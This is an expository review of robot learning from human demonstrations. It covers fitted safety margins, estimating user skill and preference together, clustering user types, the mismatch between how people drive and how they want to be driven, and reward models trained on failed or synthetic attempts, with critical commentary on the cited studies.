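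The researchers' actual rule puts two zones around each object. A point within T_min of any object gets an infinite penalty. Each object k has its own margin T_k, and a point between T_min and T_min + T_k from object k gets a penalty equal to its distance from that object. The total penalty for a valid path must stay below a budget, F_max. Within the outer zone, the formula as printed penalises a point 100 pixels away more than one 60 pixels away, which is the reverse of what a safety margin should do. The result also depends on F_max, which the researchers choose but do not report. A larger budget allows wider margins to fit the same valid paths.

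With two objects and a budget for the whole path, the limits can no longer be worked out by hand, because an invalid path may have come too close to either object or used up its budget on both. Angelov and colleagues therefore turn every labelled path into a constraint and use CP-SAT, a program that searches for numbers satisfying all the constraints. They run it once to minimize the sum of T_min and the object margins, and once to maximize it. The table gives the results in pixels, with the value from the minimizing run first.

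| Participant | T_min | Distance for object 1 | Distance for object 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–59 | 37–135 | 37–159 |
| 2 | 37–45 | 38–145 | 38–145 |
| 3 | 48–52 | 49–152 | 49–152 |

The inner distance looks fairly well determined, at least for participant 3, whose two figures differ by only 4 pixels. The outer distances look less well determined. Every lower figure for an object is exactly 1 pixel above the lower T_min, and five of the six upper figures are exactly 100 pixels above the upper T_min. Angelov and colleagues do not comment on this pattern, but it suggests that the solver stopped at preset limits of 1 and 100 pixels rather than at limits imposed by the demonstrations.

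If that is right, the data contain very little information about whether a participant wanted more room around one object than the other. The exception is the 135 pixels around object 1 for participant 1, which seems to come from the participant's own paths. Because the solver optimises the sum of the distances, a single distance may also be able to fall outside its range if another moves the opposite way.

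A distance has an advantage over a classifier's output because a person can read it and object to it. The camera looks straight down, so the researchers could have converted pixels to centimetres and asked each participant whether the result matched what they had meant. They do not report doing this, or testing the distances on new paths. The solver is also limited to rules about distance, so if a participant had rejected a path because it passed between the two objects, the solver might still have found distances that fitted the labels.

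Angelov and colleagues propose combining the two checks. Adding objects would show which kinds of object matter to a user, and a motion planner would then apply fitted distances only to those kinds. They have not tested this combination on a single task, because they added objects in the kitchen task and fitted distances in the workbench task.

### Tying a dimension to a word

The kitchen model encodes a picture as 15 numbers, none of which has a known meaning, so a tester who wants to change one thing, such as the position of a glass, has to edit the picture itself. Members of the same Edinburgh group have tried to give individual numbers a meaning during training, using words that people supply.

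Hristov, Angelov and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Relational Representations for Explaining and Learning from Demonstration*, did this for spatial relations between two objects. They grouped words that exclude each other, such as left and right, or on and off, and gave each group one number in the code. During training, a small classifier predicted the word from that number alone. So if a scene's description put the yellow cube to the left of the blue one, the error on "left" could directly change only the left–right number. Pairs without a description still contributed to training through the reconstruction of the picture.

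The synthetic data contained 6,000 scenes with four objects each, giving 72,000 ordered pairs of objects, and six groups of words. About 40% of the relations had no label, often because the word did not clearly apply. To test the code, Hristov and colleagues used it to detect which object was moving at each moment of a demonstration. The full model was right 80% of the time for left–right movements and 91% for below–above. A version without the reconstruction and without labels for the objects' own properties, such as colour, was right 50% and 54% of the time.

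Movement in and out of a tray was the exception, with the full model scoring 56%. For this group, 90% of the pairs had no labels, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because a version that differed only in lacking the object-property labels reached 78% on the same movements. The scores are also indirect evidence about meaning. They show that the code changes when an object moves, which could happen even if the left–right number partly recorded depth.

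Hristov and colleagues then converted whole demonstrations into plans made of these words. A person moving a cube from left to right may pass behind another object without intending that as part of the task, so the program keeps only the steps that occur in every demonstration. The plans generally came closer to the correct ones as the number of demonstrations grew, although objects hidden from the camera caused some errors. The method relies on the demonstrations varying, because if everyone passes behind the object, "behind" stays in the plan, just as "keep right" stays when every glass stands on the left.

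They also trained a PR2 robot on three tasks with 20 demonstrations each: putting a cube on a cup, putting a cube in a bowl and turning two cups to face each other. The model predicted the hand's position more accurately for "on" and "in" than for "facing". For "facing", it predicted the hand's tilt more accurately than its position. This roughly matches what the words mean, though the pattern may partly reflect which aspects the demonstrators happened to keep consistent.

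*Learning from Demonstration with Weakly Supervised Disentanglement* (Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2020) extended the idea to how a robot moves. A person remotely controlled the PR2 to press a sponge onto a table near a red cube 100 times. Each demonstration had one label from five pairs: left or right, front or behind, soft or hard, short or long, slow or fast. A press labelled "soft" might also have been slow, but its speed didn't need a label. The model compressed each movement into eight numbers, tied one number to each pair of words and left the other three free for everything else.

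In the main test, Hristov and Ramamoorthy generated movements from words. For each word, they drew 1,000 codes typical of it for each of five new pictures, then checked the resulting movements with rules written by hand. A press counted as slow, for example, if the arm took more than 80 of 240 time steps to reach its greatest effort. The table compares two versions of their variational autoencoder.

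| Requested word | Correct without word labels in training | Correct with word labels |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 4% | 92% |
| Hard | 95% | 100% |
| Long | 59% | 90% |
| Fast | 52% | 68% |
| Left | 80% | 95% |

The version without labels produced mostly hard presses when asked for soft ones. But a model with a different prior on its codes got "soft" right 98% of the time with or without labels.

These checks do not rely on the model's own predictions, unlike a repair test in which a classifier might be used to score its own results. They still depend on how the researchers interpreted each word, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after inspecting the data and the labels. One rule also seems to be misprinted, since it defines a press as short if the arm stays near its greatest effort for more than 50 time steps, and long otherwise. The researchers did not run the generated presses on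 the robot, so "soft" refers to the predicted effort in its joints and not to the force on the table.

Named numbers allow a more precise intervention. Hristov and Ramamoorthy changed one number at a time to see what else changed. Changing the left–right number shifted where the sponge touched the table and left the effort much the same, while changing the soft–hard number affected only the effort. They also requested all eight combinations of hardness, length and speed. If "hard, long and slow" becomes "hard, long and fast" when only the speed number changes, that number does not also control hardness or length. The models with continuous codes separated these properties better than one that used a separate category for each word.

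In a second task, pouring into a red or a blue cup, the researchers kept the code fixed and rearranged the cups in the picture. The arm movements changed more in the model trained with labels than in the one trained without. The researchers suggest that the model without labels partly ignored the picture because it could reconstruct the movement from the code alone.

None of these words indicates whether the person approves of the movement. To check a careful user's classifier this way, someone would have to tie one number to "close to the glass" and "far from the glass", then vary it while watching the validity score. The score should fall as the glass gets closer and should not change with a number that records, say, the colour of the table. Neither study connects its named numbers to a validity label.

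## When the user's type is unknown or confused with skill

In the kitchen experiment, Angelov and colleagues knew each demonstrator's type because they had assigned it. A robot in a home may not know whether the person guiding its arm is careful or aggressive. The person may also guide it badly, so a path that passes close to a glass could reflect either her preference or her lack of skill.

### A strong preference and an unsteady hand

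Suppose a person can demonstrate either a wide path or a close one, and Δ is the extra reward she gets from the wide one. In the noisy-choice model, she demonstrates the wide path with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), which depends only on the product βΔ. A clumsy person with β = 0.4 and Δ = 1 therefore chooses it about 60% of the time, as does a precise person with β = 2 and Δ = 0.2. We can't tell from these choices alone whether someone has a strong preference and low skill or a weak preference and high skill.

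This doesn't matter while the robot only picks between these two paths, since both people prefer the wide one. But suppose a tray on the table lengthens the wide path and makes it half a point worse. The clumsy person still prefers the wide path, but the precise person now prefers the close one.

The robot can tell the two people apart with a calibration task like those of Ghosal and colleagues, where it already knows the goal. If both people try to steer the arm onto a marked spot, and each values hitting it at one point, the clumsy person succeeds 60% of the time and the precise person 88%. This assumes that β is the same in both tasks, but people may well steer more carefully around real glass. The robot could also follow both paths itself and ask which one the person prefers. Her steering skill would then not affect the answer, though her judgement could still be noisy.

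### Estimating skill and preferences together

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, tried to estimate both from the same demonstrations. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the length of the path and whether it follows preferred roads. In state s, the person takes action a with probability

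P(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / T).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing to act in the same imperfect way, and V(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The temperature T measures lack of skill and corresponds to 1/β in the noisy-choice model, although the original paper writes T as β.

The main method lists many combinations of weights and temperature and raises the probability of those that explain the demonstrations well. The weights in each combination add up to one. This removes the ambiguity in the two-path example only by convention, so someone who cares half as much about everything gets twice the temperature and looks less skilled.

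The demonstrations can still show which features matter more than others, although this too is hard to separate from skill. A driver who leaves a road may have slipped, or may not care about staying on it. Repeated demonstrations help distinguish the two because a preference tends to show up consistently, whereas slips vary from one demonstration to the next.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues first simulated people driving a robot across five randomly generated grids, in 300 runs of 20 drives each. When the program assumed a wrong skill level, its regret was about 100 times that of joint estimation. The comparison favours joint estimation because the researchers always took the wrong level from a different skill group and included the true values among the joint method's candidates. When they left the true values out, the joint method's regret was about six times higher and its error in estimating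 skill tripled.

Regret was close to zero even for the least skilled simulated people, whose preferences the program recovered less accurately. This may be largely because regret compares values at the person's true temperature, and those values include a bonus for randomness. With four possible moves and a temperature of 10, the bonus can reach 13.9 points per step, far more than the preference weights, which sum to one. Low regret in these runs is therefore weak evidence that the program learned what the person wanted.

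The human data came from an earlier study in which eight users marked roads and restricted areas on the plan of a simulated warehouse, then drove a robot across it. Six recordings were usable, with one drive per person. The table shows the estimates beside what each user did.

| User | Temperature | Weight on short path | Weight on avoiding restricted areas | Weight on roads | Steps taken | Steps on roads |
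|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 148 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 130 | 85% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 168 | 76% |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 162 | 43% |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 132 | 74% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 176 | 74% |

Users 5 and 8 took the longest routes and most often drove the wrong way along a road, so their high temperatures are plausible. User 7's estimated temperature is harder to explain because it was nearly three times user 2's, even though both users drove routes of similar length, made 15 wrong-way moves each and stayed out of the restricted areas.

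Carreno-Medrano and colleagues found that user 7 could be either a skilled driver who did not care about roads or an unskilled one who did not care about restricted areas. The figures in the table are averages over both explanations. They fit a probability of about 82% for the unskilled driver (temperature 1) and 18% for the skilled one (temperature 0.3). A robot that used only the averages would treat user 7 as somewhat unskilled and mildly interested in everything, which matches neither explanation.

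The researchers then computed the best route under each user's inferred weights. These routes were shorter and had fewer turns than the users' own, which the researchers took as a sign that the method had recovered preferences from poor demonstrations. But a planner with no steering errors will produce such routes under almost any weights. User 1's computed route did not use the roads at all, although this user had drawn roads on the plan and spent 58% of the drive on them. Asking the users to choose between their own route and the computed one would have been a more direct test.

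### Finding types without labels

A robot that learns from many people has to decide whether they differ in type or only in consistency. Suppose half of a group is careful and shows the wide path 90% of the time, while the other half is aggressive and shows it 30% of the time. Overall, the group shows it 60% of the time, but so could a group of identical, noisy people. If each person shows two paths, both are wide for 45% of people in the mixed group and 36% in the uniform one. Collecting several choices from each person can therefore reveal types that are hidden when each person chooses only once.

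*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) uses expectation-maximisation (EM) to find such groups. EM is a standard method for fitting a model when some data is missing. Here the missing data is the type behind each trajectory. The program starts with random reward weights for a fixed number of types, then calculates the probability that each trajectory came from each type. If the current estimates are the 90% and 30% above, and the types are equally common, a single wide path has a 75% probability of coming from the careful type.

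Next, the program refits each type's reward by IRL, counting that path as 0.75 of a demonstration for the careful type and 0.25 for the aggressive one. It also updates its estimate of how common each type is, then repeats both steps. A real trajectory contains many actions, and each adds evidence about the type.

Someone has to choose the number of types in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) avoids this with a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows new types to appear as needed to fit the data. Neither approach guarantees that each type corresponds to a distinct preference. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give every type the same β of 0.5, so demonstrators who want the same thing but differ in skill can be split into two types, one with large rewards and one with small rewards.

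The same person may also belong to different groups at different times. In one of their examples, the same driver wants to reach a shop safely one day and rushes to a meeting the next. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) first uses EM to group students' decisions in a tutoring program by the rewards the students seemed to pursue, then lets the reward change within a single trajectory. Both steps improved predictions of what students would do, but this does not show that the inferred rewards are the students' own goals.

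Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) separate finding people's types from learning their rewards in tasks that people share with a robot (*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*). As Nikolaidis (2014) describes in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, the program first clusters people's action sequences into types and then learns a reward for each type by IRL. During the task, the robot treats the person's type as a hidden variable and updates its estimate as she acts, so it can adapt to someone who was not in the training data.

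In an experiment with 30 people, participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used this model. Anticipating an action is easier than inferring the reason for it. Two people may pick up the parts in the same order for different reasons, and clustering by sequence would put them in the same type.

### What a type label adds, and what a wrong one does

If people label their trajectories by type, the problem splits into a separate IRL problem for each type, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues point out. Labels also give the groups a meaning, whereas EM returns numbered clusters that somebody still has to interpret.

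A few wrong labels in training do limited damage to a classifier like those in the kitchen table example. Suppose careful users reject every path beside a plate, but one in five such paths in their data came from a normal user who accepted it. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the classifier outputs 0.2 for these paths instead of 0. The classifier still rejects them, but with less confidence. It would start to accept them if more than half of their labels were wrong.

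Mislabelling the person the robot is serving is more serious, because the robot then consults the wrong classifier every time. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the types' rewards, weighted by how probable each type is. If a detour is worth 10 points to a careful user and −2 to an aggressive one, a robot that gives the careful type a probability of only 25% will still take it, because the expected gain of 2.5 exceeds the expected loss of 1.5. This works only if the two types' points are comparable. With one β for everybody, a clumsy careful user's preference looks weaker than it is and may no longer outweigh the aggressive type's loss.

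A wrong label can cause a permanent error when a method treats it as a strict constraint. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a declared limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. For each demonstrator, they keep every reward function that respects this limit, then intersect these sets across demonstrators. If a wrong limit excludes the correct reward function, adding more demonstrators cannot bring it back.

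The method can provably recover the right set of rewards without any near-optimal demonstrator, provided that the imperfect ones cover enough different behaviour. The proof assumes that the declared limits never exclude the true reward. If a person declares that she is within 0.05 of the best but falls 0.08 short, her limit removes the true reward, and no later demonstrator can restore it. Declaring 0.10 would keep the true reward but also more of the wrong ones.

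The method also assumes that all users pursue the same goal with different degrees of success. A constant reward fits any behaviour, so it is always in the intersection. If a careful user and an aggressive user both declared themselves nearly optimal, the intersection would contain only rewards that barely distinguish a wide path from a close one, and the users' disagreement would look like a lack of preference.

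In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption but estimate each person's skill instead of asking for it. They model every demonstrator as a mixture of two shared policies, one optimal and one suboptimal, and define skill as the proportion of actions that come from the optimal policy. Their program alternates between estimating these proportions and learning to recognise optimal actions.

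The program cannot determine from behaviour alone which of the two policies is the good one, so it needs at least one answer from an expert. This is a small requirement if the policies differ in quality. But if one is careful and the other aggressive, the expert's answer selects the expert's own type, and the program will score users of the other type as unskilled.

### How people drive and how they want to be driven

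These methods all treat behaviour as evidence of what the person wants. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption for driving. Fifteen students, twelve aged 18 to 24, drove a 9.6-mile simulated track with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car or turning at traffic lights.

In a later session, the students rode as passengers through six of these tasks in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and the surrounding cars so that nobody would recognise their own drive, and avoided the phrase "driving style". After each task, the students rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

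The researchers also measured how defensively each person drove, using features such as the distance to the car in front, the distance at which braking began and the speed through turns. By this measure, 13 of the 15 students (87%) fell between the aggressive and defensive reference styles. Most students could therefore choose a style more or less defensive than their own, so the available options did not force the result in one direction.

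The students typically preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. The style they preferred correlated strongly with the style they believed was theirs, but that belief correlated little with how they had actually driven. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. Preferences also changed with the traffic situation, so a single label such as "defensive" describes even one person only roughly.

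Estimating β would not correct this mismatch, because the mismatch isn't noise. A driver who always follows closely would get a car that follows too closely for her as a passenger. Skill may still explain part of the result, since the students had only 5 to 10 minutes of simulator practice before the recorded drive and some late braking may have been poor control. The sample is also small and young, and a passenger in a classroom simulator is in no physical danger.

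Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports a 46-question survey in which people described their own driving, and most wanted a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than that. The simulator result showed a similar preference, but the explanation for it doesn't fit the survey, since these people wanted something different even from the way they thought they drove.

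The kitchen demonstrators guided the robot's arm, so they were at least showing what the robot should do. If the robot had instead learned by watching them carry the shaker themselves, the passenger problem would arise, because someone who carries a shaker 5 cm from her own glass may want a robot to stay 20 cm away.

### Reward models for different annotators

Basu and colleagues suggest that cars will need other kinds of guidance from users, because people may be unable to demonstrate the driving style they want. For language models, developers usually collect comparisons, in which an annotator marks the better of two answers. The annotator doesn't have to be able to write a good answer. The usual model of these choices is the two-option formula from the start of this section, in which a weak preference still looks the same as inconsistent annotation.

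Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, looked for types among 21 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They learned a vector of 16 numbers for each annotator, split the annotators into two groups by these vectors and trained a reward model for each group. A shared model predicted 52.1% of held-out choices, while the group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%.

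These gains are too small to show that the groups are real, especially since the researchers give no error bars and guessing would score 50%. They also don't report the shared model's performance on each group separately. The annotators' vectors are also weak evidence of types. The most similar pair that the researchers mention has a cosine similarity of 0.45 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). If the 21 annotators' vectors pointed in random directions, about seven of the 210 possible pairs would be at least this similar.

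In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a single model, rather than one for each group, to adapt to a new type from a few examples without retraining. They call these examples "preference demonstrations", but each is a choice between two options, not behaviour that the person produced. They also record how long each choice took, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference.

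In their model, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in reward, with random noise, until it reaches one of two fixed thresholds. If choices count as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average time is twice the reward difference. This ratio does not depend on how noisy a person is, so we can use it to distinguish the two people at the start of this section if they choose between paths instead of steering. Both choose the wide path 60% of the time, but the one with the strong preference decides five times faster on average. This only works if everyone has the same thresholds, because a cautious person who waits for more evidence will also be slow.

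Sun and colleagues tested the idea on simulated choices and on the food choices of 42 people. Types are "familiar" if they resemble those in the training data and "new" otherwise. The food results are for 16 example choices.

| Data and model | Familiar, choices only | New, choices only | Familiar, with times | New, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, simplified transformer | 93.6% | 78.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
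| Simulated, GPT-2 | 92.5% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, GPT-2 | 67.5% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Response times helped considerably with new types, although in the simulations they lowered accuracy on familiar ones. The researchers also claim that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", but their proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer that averages the examples and applies a fixed linear map. If the noise is constant, choosing an option 60% of the time implies a smaller reward difference than choosing it 88% of the time, so enough choices reveal the strength of a preference. A more flexible model could in principle use that information.

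The method also does not discover types. The theory averages choices and times over several annotators who share a reward function, and in the food experiment the researchers grouped a few participants and treated them as a new type. If people in such a group wanted different things, the model would adapt to an average that might suit none of them.

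## Failed attempts as training data

Methods that estimate a demonstrator's skill treat a clumsy path as a noisy version of a good one. If somebody labels the path as a failure, it can also serve as an example of what to avoid. Failures are often easy to collect, for example by recording learner drivers or by causing failures deliberately in a simulator.

Earlier IRL methods filtered out failures as noise. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, presented what they believed was the first IRL algorithm to learn from both successful and failed demonstrations.

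### Matching successes and moving away from failures

The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = Σ wₖ φₖ(s, a). The feature expectation μₖ is the average total of feature k over a trajectory. At the kitchen table, one feature might count the time steps that the shaker spends within 10 cm of a glass, and another might equal 1 when the shaker reaches the goal. A policy's expected reward is Σ wₖ μₖ, so a policy with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator has the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

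Many policies can match the same feature expectations. Shiarlis and colleagues start from maximum causal entropy IRL, which chooses the matching policy whose actions are most random. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and computes the policy that follows from them. If that policy collects more of feature k than the successful demonstrations did, the algorithm lowers wₖ, and if it collects less, it raises wₖ. It then recomputes the policy and repeats the adjustment until the policy's feature expectations match those of the demonstrations.

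The obvious way to add failures is to require the policy's feature expectations to differ from theirs by some minimum amount, but that constraint makes the problem hard to solve. Instead, the researchers keep the requirement to match the successes and give each feature a second weight θₖ. They look for a stationary point of

H(π) + Σ θₖ zₖ − (λ/2) Σ θₖ²,

where H(π) measures the randomness of the policy and zₖ is the policy's expectation for feature k minus the average in the failed demonstrations. Setting the derivative with respect to θₖ to zero gives θₖ = zₖ/λ. The final reward gives feature k the weight wₖ + θₖ.

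Suppose the failed paths spend an average of 6 steps near a glass and the current policy spends 2. Then z is −4, and with λ = 8 the failures add −0.5 to the weight on closeness to the glass. With λ = 2 they add −2, so a smaller λ makes failures count for more. If the failed paths and the policy all reach the goal, z for reaching the goal is zero, and the failures add no penalty for it.

The formula pushes the policy away from the failures in whichever direction it already differs from them. A policy that spent 8 steps near the glass would have a z of +2, and the failure term would reward it for staying there. Shiarlis and colleagues start with a large λ and reduce it gradually, mainly to stop the weights from oscillating. This should also help the formula push in the right direction, because the policy already resembles the successes by the time the failures have much influence.

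The update rules also limit what failures can contribute. Once training has fully converged, the policy must match the successful demonstrations exactly, as in ordinary maximum entropy IRL. Failures can therefore only speed up the search or help choose among rewards that fit the successes equally well.

### Tests with deliberately bad demonstrators

In the first simulation, a robot had to reach a target on a grid without running into a moving obstacle. Shiarlis and colleagues wrote one reward for the successful demonstrator and another for the failing one, so they could score every learned policy exactly. They tried three versions:

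| Version | Successful demonstrator seeks | Failing demonstrator seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | The target, while avoiding the obstacle | Collisions |
| Overlapping | The target, while avoiding the obstacle | Collisions and the target |
| Complementary | The target only | Collisions |

With demonstrations from five starting states, the new method earned more of the successful demonstrator's reward than ordinary IRL in all three versions. It kept this advantage in the contrasting version when the researchers used 2,000 starting states for successes but still only five for failures. They report these results as curves over 60 training iterations, so part of the advantage may be faster learning. The method also did better in a simulated factory with 512 states, where the failing demonstrator lost points for joining two parts that the successful one wanted to join.

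In a more realistic test, an expert drove a telepresence robot towards one person while avoiding another, producing 47 successful trajectories. For safety, the researchers produced 59 failures in a simulator by making the robot run into people, follow them or stand next to them. Because the true reward was unknown, they applied ordinary IRL to each set separately, treated the two learned rewards as the truth and generated new demonstrations from them. Over six runs, the new method again earned more of the reward learned from the successes than ordinary IRL did.

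This tests whether the method can recover a reward that IRL itself produced. It gives no direct evidence that people would find the robot's driving polite, and the researchers did not run the learned policy on the robot. Their failing demonstrators also pursued bad goals competently, unlike a learner driver who hits a kerb while trying to avoid it.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A failure is harder to interpret than a success because it is unclear which part of it to avoid. Suppose a robot arm crosses the table in 50 steps and knocks over a glass at step 40. The first 39 steps may be the same as those of a good path, and an arm that avoided all of them might never leave its starting point.

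Comparing feature expectations solves part of this problem, since features that occur equally often in successes and failures largely cancel out. But failures can also differ from successes in ways that did not cause the failure. If novices produced the failures and took 70 steps where the experts took 50, the failure term would penalise long paths as well as closeness to glasses. Labels on whole trajectories, like those in the kitchen study, are not enough to determine which of the two caused the failures.

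A label on the step that went wrong would be more informative, but somebody has to find that step, and it may come long before any visible damage. If the robot grips the shaker badly at step 5 and drops it at step 40, penalising step 40 will teach the robot to change its movement instead of its grip.

*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores every time step between 0 and 1. It stages the failures in a simulator that records when the gripper touches the object and when the object leaves the table, so the scoring takes little effort. The score follows progress through five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. In a collision, it rises until the impact and then decays, and in a drop, it rises until the object falls.

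These scores show where a failure becomes visible, which is not always where it was caused. The researchers produce collisions by switching off collision avoidance in the motion planner. The path is therefore wrong from the start, but its score rises until the impact. A robot trained on such scores would be rewarded for approaching the object it is about to hit, and could learn to avoid that approach only from the lower scores after the impact.

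### Making failures out of successes

Researchers usually collect large robot datasets for imitation, so these datasets contain few failures. Open X-Embodiment, for example, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Lee and colleagues turn successes from this dataset into failures to train RoboReward, a vision-language model. Given a video and an instruction, RoboReward outputs a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

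One technique keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure at "clean the pot" and a partial success at "place the pepper on the shelf". GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans four instructions, one for each score from 1 to 4. A smaller language model writes them, and GPT-5 mini rejects the set if the scores do not fit. The other technique cuts the video short under its original instruction, so that the robot stops partway through the task.

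The training data also include RoboArena, a collection of real attempts by robot policies that people had scored for progress. Lee and colleagues trained two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on all 45,072 examples. They also built a benchmark of 2,831 further examples that shares no task descriptions with the training set.

One person checked each benchmark example, and the researchers discarded the rejected ones. The checker saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's explanation for it before deciding. This check should catch obvious mistakes, but it is weaker than asking people to score the videos independently.

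The table gives the average distance between predicted and correct scores for some of the 22 models in the comparison. Lower is better.

| Model | All data sources | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before reward training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
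| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

A small specialised model thus did better than much larger general ones from 2025. GPT-5 mini may have placed second partly because it was used to filter the examples, although it also beat GPT-5 on RoboArena, where people had given the scores. Reward training improved the 8-billion-parameter model by 0.227 overall but by only 0.079 on RoboArena.

Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to the reward model. They tested each resulting policy 20 times.

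| Source of reward | Toy monkey placed on towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The improvement over the starting policy is large enough to be convincing. The remaining gap to human rewards is less certain, because with 20 trials the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 27% to 73% for the 50% result and about 51% to 91% for the 75% result. Some of Gemini's errors were large. It once gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had left the drawer closed, and once gave only 2 to a robot that had opened it.

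### Comparing failures instead of scoring them

Changing an instruction or cutting a video gives a failure with a known score, but real failures often have no obvious score. For example, a robot may approach the goal, drop the object and start again. *Robometer* pairs each such attempt with an expert demonstration of the same task. The model learns to predict which of the two videos is better, so nobody has to score the failed attempt.

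The developers form other pairs without failed attempts by comparing an expert video with a version in which part of the action runs backwards, or with a video of a different task. The model also learns to predict progress, which they define for an expert demonstration as the share of the video that has elapsed.

They tested these additions on 976 new trajectories from three institutions, including failed, mediocre and successful attempts. In the table, a ranking score of 1 means the model puts every pair of attempts at the same task in the right order, and −1 means it reverses every pair. The last column is the average difference in final reward between successes and failures.

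| Training | Ranking score | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Failed attempts helped, but about 70% of the total gain in ranking came from comparisons that did not use them. RoboReward scored 0.50 with 4 billion parameters and 0.47 with 8 billion on the same test. The developers' own model reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so most of its lead over RoboReward came from its own larger dataset.

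In reinforcement learning on a real robot, Robometer's rewards raised success on a single-stage task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. *Robometer* reports that RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. This is surprising because training on mismatched instructions should have taught RoboReward to check which object the instruction named.

A comparison still labels the whole trajectory. If the expert's video is labeled better than the failed one, the model must infer whether the grasp, the route or the final drop made the difference.

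### Staging collisions and drops

Fang and colleagues argue that reused successes never contain the physical events of a failure. Their simulator disables collision avoidance to cause a collision, shifts the grasp target so that the gripper closes on air, and rotates the hand at random during transport so that the object falls. Automatic checks discard runs in which the intended failure did not happen, such as when the gripper caught the object despite the shifted target. The simulator produced 12,481 episodes, of which 2,303 were undisturbed successes. The researchers added episodes from three existing datasets, for a total of 26,579.

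When Fang and colleagues trained the model without failed trajectories, its average error rose 62%, from 0.0809 to 0.1312. This supports the use of failures but does not isolate their value. Fang and colleagues do not mention replacing the failures, which make up more than half of the dataset, so the second model may also have had far fewer examples. The test also includes failed trajectories whose scores fall after the failure, a pattern that a model trained only on successes would have had little chance to learn.

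The comparison with other reward models is even less informative, because each team measures against its own definition of progress, and a model that ranks attempts correctly can still have a high error if it uses a different scale. On this test, RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.230 and Robometer 0.366, the reverse of their order in Robometer's own ranking test. Robometer's error was also higher than that of the general model it was built from, which was 0.289.

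Adding DenseReward's scores to an existing reinforcement learning method raised success on a real robot from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each policy had only 10 trials, so these gains are two and three extra successes. It is also unclear how much the failed attempts in the training data contributed, since nobody repeated the robot experiment with a reward model trained without them.

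### Do synthetic near misses resemble real ones?

Lee and colleagues define a near miss as an attempt that almost completed the task, whereas a careful user at the kitchen table would mean a path that reached the goal but almost touched a glass. Their scoring rules consider only the final state, so a robot that brushed past every glass and put the shaker down in the right place would get a 5. Training on videos that are cut short or paired with different instructions cannot teach a reward model to penalize passing too close to a glass unless the instruction mentions the glasses.

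Even for completing tasks, the synthetic failures leave out many real ones, such as a gripper sliding off a handle. In a video with a changed instruction, every movement is competent, and a shortened video shows a robot doing well until the recording stops.

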